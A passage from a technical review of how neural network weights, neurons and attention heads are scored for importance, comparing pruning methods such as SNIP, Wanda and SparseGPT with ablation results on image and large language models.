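*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) applies the first-order score to an untrained network. Lee and colleagues call the score "connection sensitivity" and write that they can show that the connections it keeps are relevant to the task.

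GraSP, from *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (2020), aims to keep the gradients large so that the pruned network can still learn. It gives weight q the score −w_q(Hg)_q, and deleting that weight changes the sum of the squared gradients by about twice its score. Deleting a weight with a higher score therefore raises this sum more or lowers it less.

SynFlow, from *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020), scores weights without training data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs to get R. A weight's score is a sum over the paths through it, as in Gonon and colleagues' score. In the three-neuron network of the first section, the outgoing weights of neurons 1, 2 and 3 score 0.2, 2.5 and 3, which ranks the neurons in the same order as the damage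 from setting each to zero. Recomputing the scores after each small pruning step prevents *layer collapse*, in which pruning removes a whole layer and leaves the network untrainable.

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared these methods with magnitude pruning before and after training. The methods applied before training generally beat random pruning, but none was as accurate as magnitude pruning after training. VGG-16 kept its full accuracy on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of its weights removed at random, up to 59% removed by SNIP or SynFlow, or up to 93.1% removed by magnitude after training.

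### Do the masks choose particular weights?

The researchers shuffled each early method's mask within its layers, which keeps the number of weights removed from each layer but makes their positions random. No early method lost accuracy, and SynFlow sometimes gained. Giving the weights new starting values did no harm either. The useful information in the masks was therefore how many weights to remove from each layer rather than which ones. This undercuts the claim that SNIP identifies specific connections relevant to the task.

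The result is easiest to understand for magnitude pruning before training, because the weights are still random and only their typical size differs between layers. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread of starting values, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. In a different test, they reversed GraSP's ranking to remove the weights it rated most important, and accuracy did not change.

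Shuffling masks based on trained magnitudes, by contrast, lowered accuracy. So after training, magnitude does select useful individual weights, but other scores do too. When the researchers trained the network for a while before pruning it, SNIP and SynFlow also became more accurate and increasingly sensitive to shuffling, and SNIP came nearly as close to the accuracy of rewound tickets as magnitude did. Whether the network had been trained before pruning mattered more than whether the score used magnitude or gradients.

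Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They computed masks from images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data. Accuracy did not fall for SNIP, GraSP or tickets reset to their starting values, nor did it fall when they rearranged the masks within layers. They then stopped using scores and picked the weights at random, using a simple formula to keep a larger share of the early layers than of the late ones. With 98% of the weights removed from a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, these *random tickets* reached 60.1% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for lottery tickets, 59.3% for GraSP and 48.0% for SNIP.

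Lottery tickets survived this test, although Frankle and Carbin's had depended on their starting values. But Su and colleagues used larger networks and reset them to the very start of training at a high learning rate, and the rewinding experiments had found no advantage over random masks under those conditions. Learning rate rewinding did depend on what the network had learned, since shuffling the trained values among the kept positions lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-32 with a tenth of its weights remaining from 94.1% to 92.4%.

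More recent experiments complicate the division between masks made before and after training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a method that learns a whole mask at or near the start of training instead of scoring weights one by one. Its masks do lose accuracy when shuffled, so it is possible to choose useful individual weights that early, and earlier methods may have struggled partly because they scored weights independently. By contrast, *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling within layers or drawing new starting values gave about the same accuracy as the winning ticket. Those networks learn a probability distribution for each weight, so they may not be fully comparable to ordinary networks.

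*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) suggests why a good mask may fail with new starting values. A network's hidden neurons have no fixed order, so a second network may learn a similar solution with its neurons arranged differently. The mask then removes the wrong connections, because the usefulness of each position in the mask depends on what the neurons around it will learn. Reordering the mask to match the second network recovered part of the lost accuracy.

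### Useful for training and useful in the trained network

Lottery ticket experiments support the claim that a weight is useful for training a sparse network, at least as part of a set of weights. They don't show that the weight does a particular job in the trained network, such as helping to detect an edge in an image.

Even the first claim concerns more than the size of weights. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies networks that compute logical formulas and are small enough for researchers to read what each part has learned. It describes a ticket as a mask and its initial weight values, and concludes that tickets do not form simply through growth in weight magnitude.

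The second claim doesn't follow from the first because, as in ordinary retraining, the remaining weights can learn to replace the removed ones. The best evidence connecting the two claims is that successive solutions lie in the same low-error region. If a network changes little from one round to the next, many of its weights may keep similar roles. Paul and colleagues found that in the early rounds, the pruned network stayed inside the region even before retraining, so the removed weights contributed little that the remaining weights did not already provide. In later rounds, pruning moved the network out of the region, and it returned only after retraining. On ImageNet, error barriers also separated the solutions from the earliest and last successful rounds, so the small changes between rounds had added up.

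Testing the second claim requires knowing how removing connections affects the trained network. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) estimates these effects with SNIP's formula to find the connections that an image network needs for a chosen feature, without fine-tuning the network. The score there reflects a learned function, which does not exist before training.

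## Why do scores for pruning large language models include activations?

When engineers prune a large language model without retraining it, the score has to predict the immediate damage, and weight magnitude does this badly. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the smaller half of the weights in each layer of LLaMA-7B, and its perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29. When they chose the weights with their own score, Wanda, which also uses activations, perplexity rose only to 7.26.

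### Small weights on large inputs

A weight in a linear layer multiplies one input and adds the product to one output, so deleting the weight changes the output by that product. In large language models, some inputs are far larger than others. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that once models reach about 6 billion weights, a few dimensions of the *hidden state* (the list of numbers each layer passes to the next) have values about 100 times larger than usual. Setting these dimensions to zero badly damages the model's predictions.

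A weight of 0.01 on such an input contributes as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary input, but magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight first. The two-input linear model in the second section had the same problem.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the failure comes from comparing weights on different inputs. They ranked each weight only against others with the same input, rather than against the whole layer, and removed half of each group. This lowered the perplexity of magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 8.86 without using any activation data. Wanda and magnitude choose the same weights within such a group, because the input is the same for every weight.

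### From Optimal Brain Surgeon to Wanda

SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time to limit the change in the layer's output on a small sample of text, called the *calibration data*. Let X be a table with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the sample and one column for each input of the layer. If pruning changes the weights of one output neuron by δ, the squared error in its output is ‖Xδ‖² = δᵀXᵀXδ.

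This error is exactly quadratic, with Hessian H = 2XᵀX. Its gradient at δ = 0 is exactly zero, since the unpruned layer reproduces its own output perfectly. Two of the three assumptions behind Optimal Brain Damage therefore hold automatically, however long the model has trained. Only the interactions between weights remain, and Wanda follows from ignoring them:

1. The Optimal Brain Surgeon score of weight j is w_j² / (2[H⁻¹]_jj), which here equals w_j² / [(XᵀX)⁻¹]_jj. SparseGPT uses this score, with a small constant added to the diagonal of XᵀX to keep the inverse stable.
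2. Keep only the diagonal of XᵀX. Its entry for input j is ‖X_j‖², the sum of the squared values of that input over the sample, so the matching entry of the inverse is 1/‖X_j‖².
3. The score becomes w_j²‖X_j‖². Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking and gives |w_j|·‖X_j‖.

For the weight from input j to output i, the Wanda score is |W_ij|·‖X_j‖. Its square is exactly the error in the layer's output when only that weight is deleted. The score needs no gradients because the activations alone determine the error's curvature. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) orders the three methods by how much they use of the matrix that describes the inputs: magnitude uses none of it, Wanda uses its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses all of it.

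SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes, working through 128 inputs at a time, while Wanda leaves them unchanged. Wanda ranks the weights of each output neuron separately and removes the same share from each. It prunes the layers in order, so each layer's scores reflect the pruning of earlier layers. Computing the scores for LLaMA-7B took Wanda 0.54 seconds and SparseGPT 203 seconds.

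### How the scores compare

Sun, Liu and colleagues reported these perplexities on Wikipedia text after removing half of the weights.

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.68 | 3.56 | 5.12 | 3.12 |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 5.90 | 14.89 | 4.98 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 4.57 | 6.42 | 3.98 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 4.57 | 6.51 | 3.98 |

Wanda matched SparseGPT, and adjusting the remaining weights after Wanda pruning brought no gain. But with 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, the adjustment lowered Wanda's perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65.

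Pruning by magnitude does even worse on newer models. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) removed half the weights in three Llama 3.1 models.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.84 | 2.64 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | 150.9 | 17.91 | 40.27 |
| Wanda | 8.76 | 5.29 | 2.75 |
| SparseGPT | 7.80 | 4.94 | 2.59 |

Magnitude pruning damaged the largest model more than the 70B one, so it does not fail only on small models. SparseGPT did better than Wanda on all three models, and the gap between them grows with heavier pruning. With 70% of the weights pruned from LLaMA-2-7B, *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports a perplexity of 28 for SparseGPT, 77 for Wanda and about 50,000 for magnitude pruning.

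Kong and colleagues also tried measuring how much an input varies around its mean, instead of its size. Their score, Wisp, replaces ‖X_j‖ with the typical difference between two values of the input. With 65% of Llama 2 7B removed, this lowered perplexity from 18.81 to 14.61. They used Wisp only in the two weight matrices that feed the MLP neurons, the ordinary neurons between attention layers. In the *down projection*, the matrix that takes those neurons' outputs as input, size worked slightly better than variation.

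As with image networks, the choice of score matters less when the remaining weights are adjusted after pruning. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that, with local readjustment, the differences between scores disappeared as models grew, and magnitude sometimes matched or slightly beat SparseGPT.

### A layer's output and the model's behaviour

Wanda and SparseGPT estimate how much pruning changes a layer's output, not the whole model's behavior. *OPTIMA* (2025) states the assumption that connects the two, which is that the error at the end of the network will be small if each layer's output stays close to the original.

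The three-neuron network of the first section shows how this can fail. Over examples A and B, its two inputs have norms of 1.4 and 2.8. The weight of 1 from the second input to neuron 1 therefore gets a Wanda score of 2.8, and the weight of −1 from the first input to neuron 3 gets 1.4. But deleting the higher-scoring weight raises the average loss by only 0.03, while deleting the other raises it by 0.30, because the output neuron multiplies neuron 1's activation by 0.1 and neuron 3's by 3. Wanda avoids this comparison by ranking weights only within each neuron, but it then removes the same fraction of weights from every neuron, regardless of how much each neuron affects later layers.

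It's hard to correct a pruning score for later computation by reasoning about only one step of it. Attention layers use a function called softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every attention score in a row. *QK-Wanda* (2026) tested a pruning score that disregards these harmless errors. Using this score raised perplexity from 10.65 to 16.46 on Llama-3.2-1B with half of the weights removed. According to the paper, the score still leaves out a later step, the encoding of word positions, and evaluates each deletion separately, although pruning removes many weights together.

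Gradients offer a more direct way to include later layers. A 2023 method called GBLM scores a weight by (αG_ij + ‖X_j‖)·|W_ij|, where G_ij is the size of the loss gradient for that weight and α is a constant. To save memory, *Wanda++* (Yang, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient from the output of a single block of layers instead of from the final loss. It also adjusts the remaining weights in each block. Together, these changes lowered perplexity by 7% to 20% compared with Wanda on four LLaMA models when two of every four weights were removed. The gains were smaller when half the weights were removed without that pattern, and the weight adjustments helped more than the gradients did.

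*F-WANDA* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain from reweighting Wanda's scores with average squared gradients. With half of the weights removed, fluency was the same as with Wanda, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was higher by 1.6 percentage points for a 7B model and 1.4 points for a 13B model. The advantage disappeared when the score used the square of the average gradient instead, because positive and negative gradients cancel across tokens. Molchanov and colleagues had encountered the same cancellation in image networks.

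Pruning that preserves layer outputs also seems to preserve much of what interpretability researchers study inside a model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that splits a model's activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half of the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders trained on the original models worked nearly as well on the pruned models' activations as autoencoders trained on the pruned models.

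### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describes activations much larger than those in the hidden-state dimensions that motivated Wanda. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per hidden state, with a median size of about 0.2. At most four of them are *massive*, and the largest has a size of about 2,600. The massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither dimension is among the ten in the model that meet Dettmers and colleagues' definition of an outlier, which requires large values at many tokens.

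Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by changing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run normally. Accuracy below is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
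| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

As a control, they set the same number of median-sized activations to zero, and performance did not drop. So the model depends on the massive activations, which work as built-in constants rather than carrying information about the text. Their values hardly change from one input to another. The largest averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. In later layers, most attention goes to the tokens that hold these activations, and Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that this adds a nearly fixed term to attention's output.

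Activation size therefore correctly indicates that the model needs these values, but it would mislead a researcher looking for the parts that process a particular input. The effect of removal is ambiguous in the same way, because the massive activations would rank at the top if ablation replaced them with zeros and near the bottom if it replaced them with their averages.

### One weight among thousands

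In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations to single weights. They deleted one weight from an early down projection in LLaMA-7B and compared the result with deleting the model's 7,000 largest other weights.

| | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" deleted | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 |

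Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, but the super weight stands out because its input is an unusually large activation. The product of the two dominates one of the layer's outputs, making that output a massive activation. Yu and colleagues therefore locate super weights by running one prompt through the model and looking for a down projection with a spike in both its input and its output. In LLaMA-2-7B, the super weight they found writes to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations.

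Deleting LLaMA-7B's super weight shrank its massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation but not the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without the weight, the model gives higher probabilities to common function words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

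Magnitude pruning would keep the super weight because it is large, so super weights don't explain why magnitude pruning fails. But they show that magnitude is also a poor way to find the most important weights, because it ranks the super weight among thousands of other large weights that hardly matter.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the damage in five models by deleting the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five other models, they deleted the two largest weights in the down projections, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had larger top weights than OLMo-1B, where deleting two super weights had raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. The five unharmed models may still have super weights, since the researchers did not search them for activation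 spikes.

They also trained only selected weights of OLMo-1B on a science quiz. Training the 4,096 top-ranked candidates for super weights lowered accuracy from 60.65% to 26.30%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64.18%, although they ran this control only once. As with lottery tickets, the weights a trained model relies on need not be the most useful ones to train.

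### Small weights and difficult tasks

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights on the assumption that they are dispensable. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argue that this assumption holds only for easy tasks. They pruned several language models this way and varied the difficulty of the test, for example by adding answer options to multiple-choice questions, lengthening the passage that contained the answer, or giving fewer worked examples in the prompt. Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights without any drop in its MMLU score when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none.

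Removing more weights steadily lowered performance. The rank correlation between the amount of pruning and the damage was at least 0.975 at each of seven difficulty levels. Performance fell faster on the harder versions, and this, rather than the correlations, is the evidence that harder tasks suffer more. Wanda and SparseGPT showed the same pattern, and their advantage over magnitude pruning was larger on easy tasks.

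The way Yin and colleagues measured damage may exaggerate the effect. They divided each drop in score by the unpruned model's score, but guessing gives a higher score when there are fewer options, which leaves less room to fall. A model that falls to chance loses about 29% of its score if it started at 70% on two-option questions, but half if it started at 50% on four-option questions.

Their fine-tuning experiments provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, in four ways: with all weights free to change, with the small weights frozen, with the small weights removed, and with the small weights removed but free to grow back. The two versions that kept the original small values did better than the two that lost them. On easier tasks, freezing 90% of the weights did not hurt performance, so the values from pretraining mattered rather than the number of weights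 left to train. However, fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so longer training might have repaired more of the damage.

More recent results don't always fit the hypothesis. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests Wanda by deleting half the weights in only one of the matrices that feed the MLP neurons, and reports average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The score fell from 10.4% to 1.9% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and from 37.7% to 21.1% for one with 3 billion, but only from 40.2% to 39.4% for one with 7 billion. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an AI judge rated a model's reasoning on competition mathematics slightly higher after Wanda had removed 20% of its weights (2.63 compared with 2.50, and 2.30 compared with 2.23 when the model could reason for longer). Wanda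 and magnitude pruning remove different weights, so these results limit the claim about difficult tasks more than the claim about small weights.

### Ranking neurons by activity, then retraining

NVIDIA's Minitron method, a form of structured pruning, ranks neurons, attention heads and hidden dimensions by activation size alone. For hidden dimension j, the score is

I_j = Σ_ℓ (average of |a_ℓj| over the calibration data)²,

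where a_ℓj is the activation of that dimension in layer ℓ. A similar formula ranks the MLP neurons. Unlike Wanda, these scores include no weights, so they would rate neuron 1 in the three-neuron network highest although it does the least damage when set to zero.

The method can measure the damage from removing whole layers because a model has only a few dozen of them, compared with many thousands of neurons. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a version of Minitron that bypasses each possible run of consecutive layers in turn, recomputes the loss and removes the run whose absence raises it least.

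Minitron then retrains the smaller model by *distillation*, which teaches it to reproduce the original model's probabilities for the next token. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to cut a Polish language model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion weights. The smaller model kept about 90% of the original's performance and ran up to 50% faster. But it also went through instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning after distillation, so the 90% is weak evidence that the removed neurons had mattered little to the original.

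### Calibration data

All the activation-based scores depend on the text used to compute them, but some require estimating more from it than others. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda uses 4,096 norms, while SparseGPT uses a matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. As expected from this difference, Sun, Liu and colleagues found Wanda much more robust with little data. LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda had a perplexity of 7.66 when the scores were computed from a single text sequence, compared with 7.26 for the usual 128.

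The kind of calibration text can even change which method performs best. Sun, Liu and colleagues calibrated on C4, a collection of web pages, and tested on Wikipedia text. Kong and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text as well. These are the perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B with half of its weights removed.

| Calibration text | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.89 | 6.42 | 6.51 |
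| Wikipedia | 14.89 | 6.31 | 6.09 |

Magnitude pruning uses no calibration data, so its identical result suggests that the two test set-ups match. SparseGPT and Wanda both improved when the calibration text resembled the test, but SparseGPT improved more and overtook Wanda. SparseGPT's lead on the Llama 3.1 models may therefore be partly due to the choice of calibration text.

Any claim about which weights matter depends on the sample text in the same way. If an input is active only when the model processes code, its norm over a sample of encyclopedia articles will be close to zero. Wanda will then give every weight on that input a low score, however much the model relies on them for programming.

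## Do the most active neurons and attention heads matter most?

Unlike Wanda, many interpretability methods rank a model's parts by activation alone, and researchers then study the top-ranked parts. Testing whether those parts matter most requires removing them and measuring how much worse the model performs.

### How researchers rank by size

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, calls this approach "magnitude analysis". For neurons, the score may be the mean activation over a set of texts, or the difference between the means on two sets, such as texts in two styles. For attention heads, it is often the *attention weight*. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to, and a large share on images or words of refusal suggests the head's function. For hidden states,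 the score is usually the norm, or length, of the vector.

The main advantage of these scores is that they take little compute. One run of the model scores every component, with no backward pass or extra classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend magnitude as a first screen before stricter tests. They warn that a later layer may cancel a strong signal, and that a component will look unimportant if the chosen texts don't activate it.

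Comparing two sets of inputs can work well. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) tried to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from imitating particular painters. They computed Wanda scores on prompts for objects "in Van Gogh style" and on the same prompts without the style. They then deleted weights that scored near the top of their row on the style prompts and higher on those prompts than on the plain ones. Deleting about 0.12% of the model's weights erased the style, and the model could still draw the objects. But Wanda scores depend on weights as well as activations, and the comparison with plain prompts protects many of the weights the model needs for any picture.

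Rankings by norm alone can be fragile. Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, rank tokens by the norm of their hidden state in layer 8 of BERT, a language model from 2018. For "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the top three were "prime" (21.98), "minister" (21.41) and "Canada" (21.40), and they conclude that the layer favours words that carry meaning. But "of" scored 21.38, and differences this small can't separate important words from unimportant ones. In a second set of figures for the same sentence and layer, "of" came second, ahead of "prime" and "minister". In a similar question about France, the question mark came second.

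### Selective neurons in image networks

A neuron that responds to one kind of picture and ignores the rest is easy to interpret, so such neurons have received a lot of attention. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether they also matter more than other neurons. They measured a neuron's *class selectivity* as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

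where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron with means of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Means of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.5, so rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change its selectivity. Like raw activation, though, the score ignores what later layers do with the signal.

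Morcos and colleagues set each neuron or feature map to zero in turn and recorded the change in test loss. In a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading.

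They replaced feature maps with zeros because replacing them with their means did significantly more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2 small. One possible reason for the difference is that ReLU units often output zero, so later layers were trained on inputs that contain many zeros.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses amount to a drop of only 0.1 points.

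An invented example with 100 equally common classes shows how the measure can reverse a ranking.

| | Selective neuron | Unselective neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on the worst-hit class | 20 points | 0.5 points |
| Accuracy lost on each of the other 99 | 0 | 0.5 points |
| Overall accuracy lost | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

Zhou and colleagues found this reversal in the place-recognition network. Removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more. In the last convolutional layer, over half of the units, each removed on its own, lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points.

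The largest of 365 noisy differences will be above zero even for a useless unit, so this measure needs a control. Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in the layer's activation space, each a mixture of many units, and the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when single units were removed. They also removed units one at a time, choosing whichever unit most hurt a given class. Removing five units this way lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

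The two studies therefore agree that selectivity is a poor guide to which neurons the network needs overall, but helps to identify neurons that matter for particular classes. Even that link may be weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a follow-up that also measured damage to the worst-hit class, found that the correlation between selectivity and this damage was only about 0.22 in absolute value, and that many highly selective neurons were unimportant for every class. In Zhou and colleagues' network, the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both overall and class-specific damage, so this simple pruning score was more broadly useful than selectivity.

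Removing one neuron at a time can also hide the importance of neurons that duplicate each other. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single neurons, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed neurons in groups. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed how selective neurons became during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) recounts that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less made them more robust to natural distortions. These experiments show how selectivity affects what a network learns, but not whether a trained network relies on its selective neurons.

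### Large attention weights on short vectors

Attention weights have a more specific problem, which is that they are only half of a product. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),

where α_ij is the attention weight on token j and f(x_j) is that token's *value vector* after the head's output weights have transformed it. A large weight on a short vector adds little. Suppose a head reads two tokens.

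| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Transformed value vector | (0.2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Contribution to the output | (0.18, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Length of the contribution | 0.18 | 0.4 |

Token A gets nine times as much attention, but token B contributes more than twice as much to the output, which is (0.18, 0.4).

BERT behaves like this with the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. The separator gets very large attention weights, but earlier studies had found that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector, so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they did not get less attention.

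The length of the contribution is a better score than the attention weight, but it still measures only size. If later layers in the example use only the first coordinate, token A provides everything they use. The effect of removing a token also depends on the method. Deleting A's contribution changes the output by only 0.18. Deleting A from the text gives B all the attention and changes the output to (0, 4), because the large weight on A was keeping the head's output small. Kobayashi and colleagues' results support this interpretation of the separator, and the tokens with massive activations attract attention in a similar way.

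Researchers still often use attention weights to form hypotheses. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses them to look for important sentences in a language model's reasoning, with the caveat that they don't necessarily imply causal links. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector and then by the measured effect of transferring the head's output from one run to another.

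### Which heads survive pruning?

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied a sensitivity score from pruning to attention heads. They first removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence, only eight significantly changed BLEU, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that in newer models, most heads in the middle layers can have almost no effect when masked.

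To choose many heads for removal, Michel and colleagues put a gate on each head and averaged the absolute slope of the loss with respect to the gate:

I_h = average over inputs of |A_h · ∂L/∂A_h|,

where A_h is the head's output. This is activation times gradient, and they point out that it is equivalent to Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 score. The absolute value prevents cancellation between inputs. With this ranking they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss and without retraining. As in Evci's experiments, ranking by the measured effect of each single removal did worse.

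Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, compared a size-based score with relevance propagation. They called a head "confident" if its largest attention weight was high on average. Confident heads tended to be relevant. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which attended to the rarest words in the sentence. It had low confidence, so a ranking by peak attention would have missed it.

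They then added gates to the heads and trained the model further with a penalty for every open gate. An English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the original with only 10 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence. Heads with recognisable jobs, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, survived longest. But the heads kept learning during pruning, and some jobs moved from one head to another. A head's survival is therefore stronger evidence that the model needs the job than that the original model depended on that particular head.

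### Removal tests in recent language models

These experiments used models that are now old and small. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, comparing 12 scores for identifying inactive attention heads on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They used each score to classify heads as inactive on each input, set those heads to zero, and measured accuracy on the MMLU exam.

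The best score overall was a head's average output norm divided by the average for its layer. It ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. On average, more than 12% of the heads could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The usual score for inactive heads, a large attention weight on the first token, missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. Dividing by the layer average helps because scales differ between layers, as they do in image networks. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 can belong to the largest head in the first layer or the smallest head in a late layer.

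This is good evidence that the heads with the smallest outputs matter least, which makes sense because replacing a near-zero output with zero barely changes what later layers receive. It doesn't follow that the heads with the largest outputs matter most.

Tests of only the top-ranked units give less support to size as a measure of importance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to find the 1% of units most responsive to each grammatical rule in several language models. Replacing these units with their mean activation lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the damage had little to do with which units the researchers picked.

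The mismatch is larger for learned mixing weights. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies a kind of transformer in which each layer uses attention to set how much it takes from earlier stages of the network. In the MLP layers, 60% of this weight went to the current stage, and removing that input lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The original word embeddings got less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38. Removing another source, which got about 9% of the weight, had no detectable effect.

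Attention to single inputs can be equally misleading. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that, in a small transformer trained on sequences from number theory, positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. But position 31 had the largest effect when the researchers replaced its activations, even though it received less than 1% of the attention in the head they examined. Position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Attention correctly showed that the prime-numbered positions mattered as a group, but not which of them mattered most.

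The choice of importance score makes less difference in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), which removes six heads at a time from a classifier. Among heads that help the classifier recognise positive cases, removing those with the largest contributions lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.007. Removing those whose output pushed furthest towards the right answer lowered it by 0.009, and combining the two criteria lowered it by 0.014. For negative cases, the direction of the push was the best criterion on its own. Six heads may be too few to separate the importance scores clearly.

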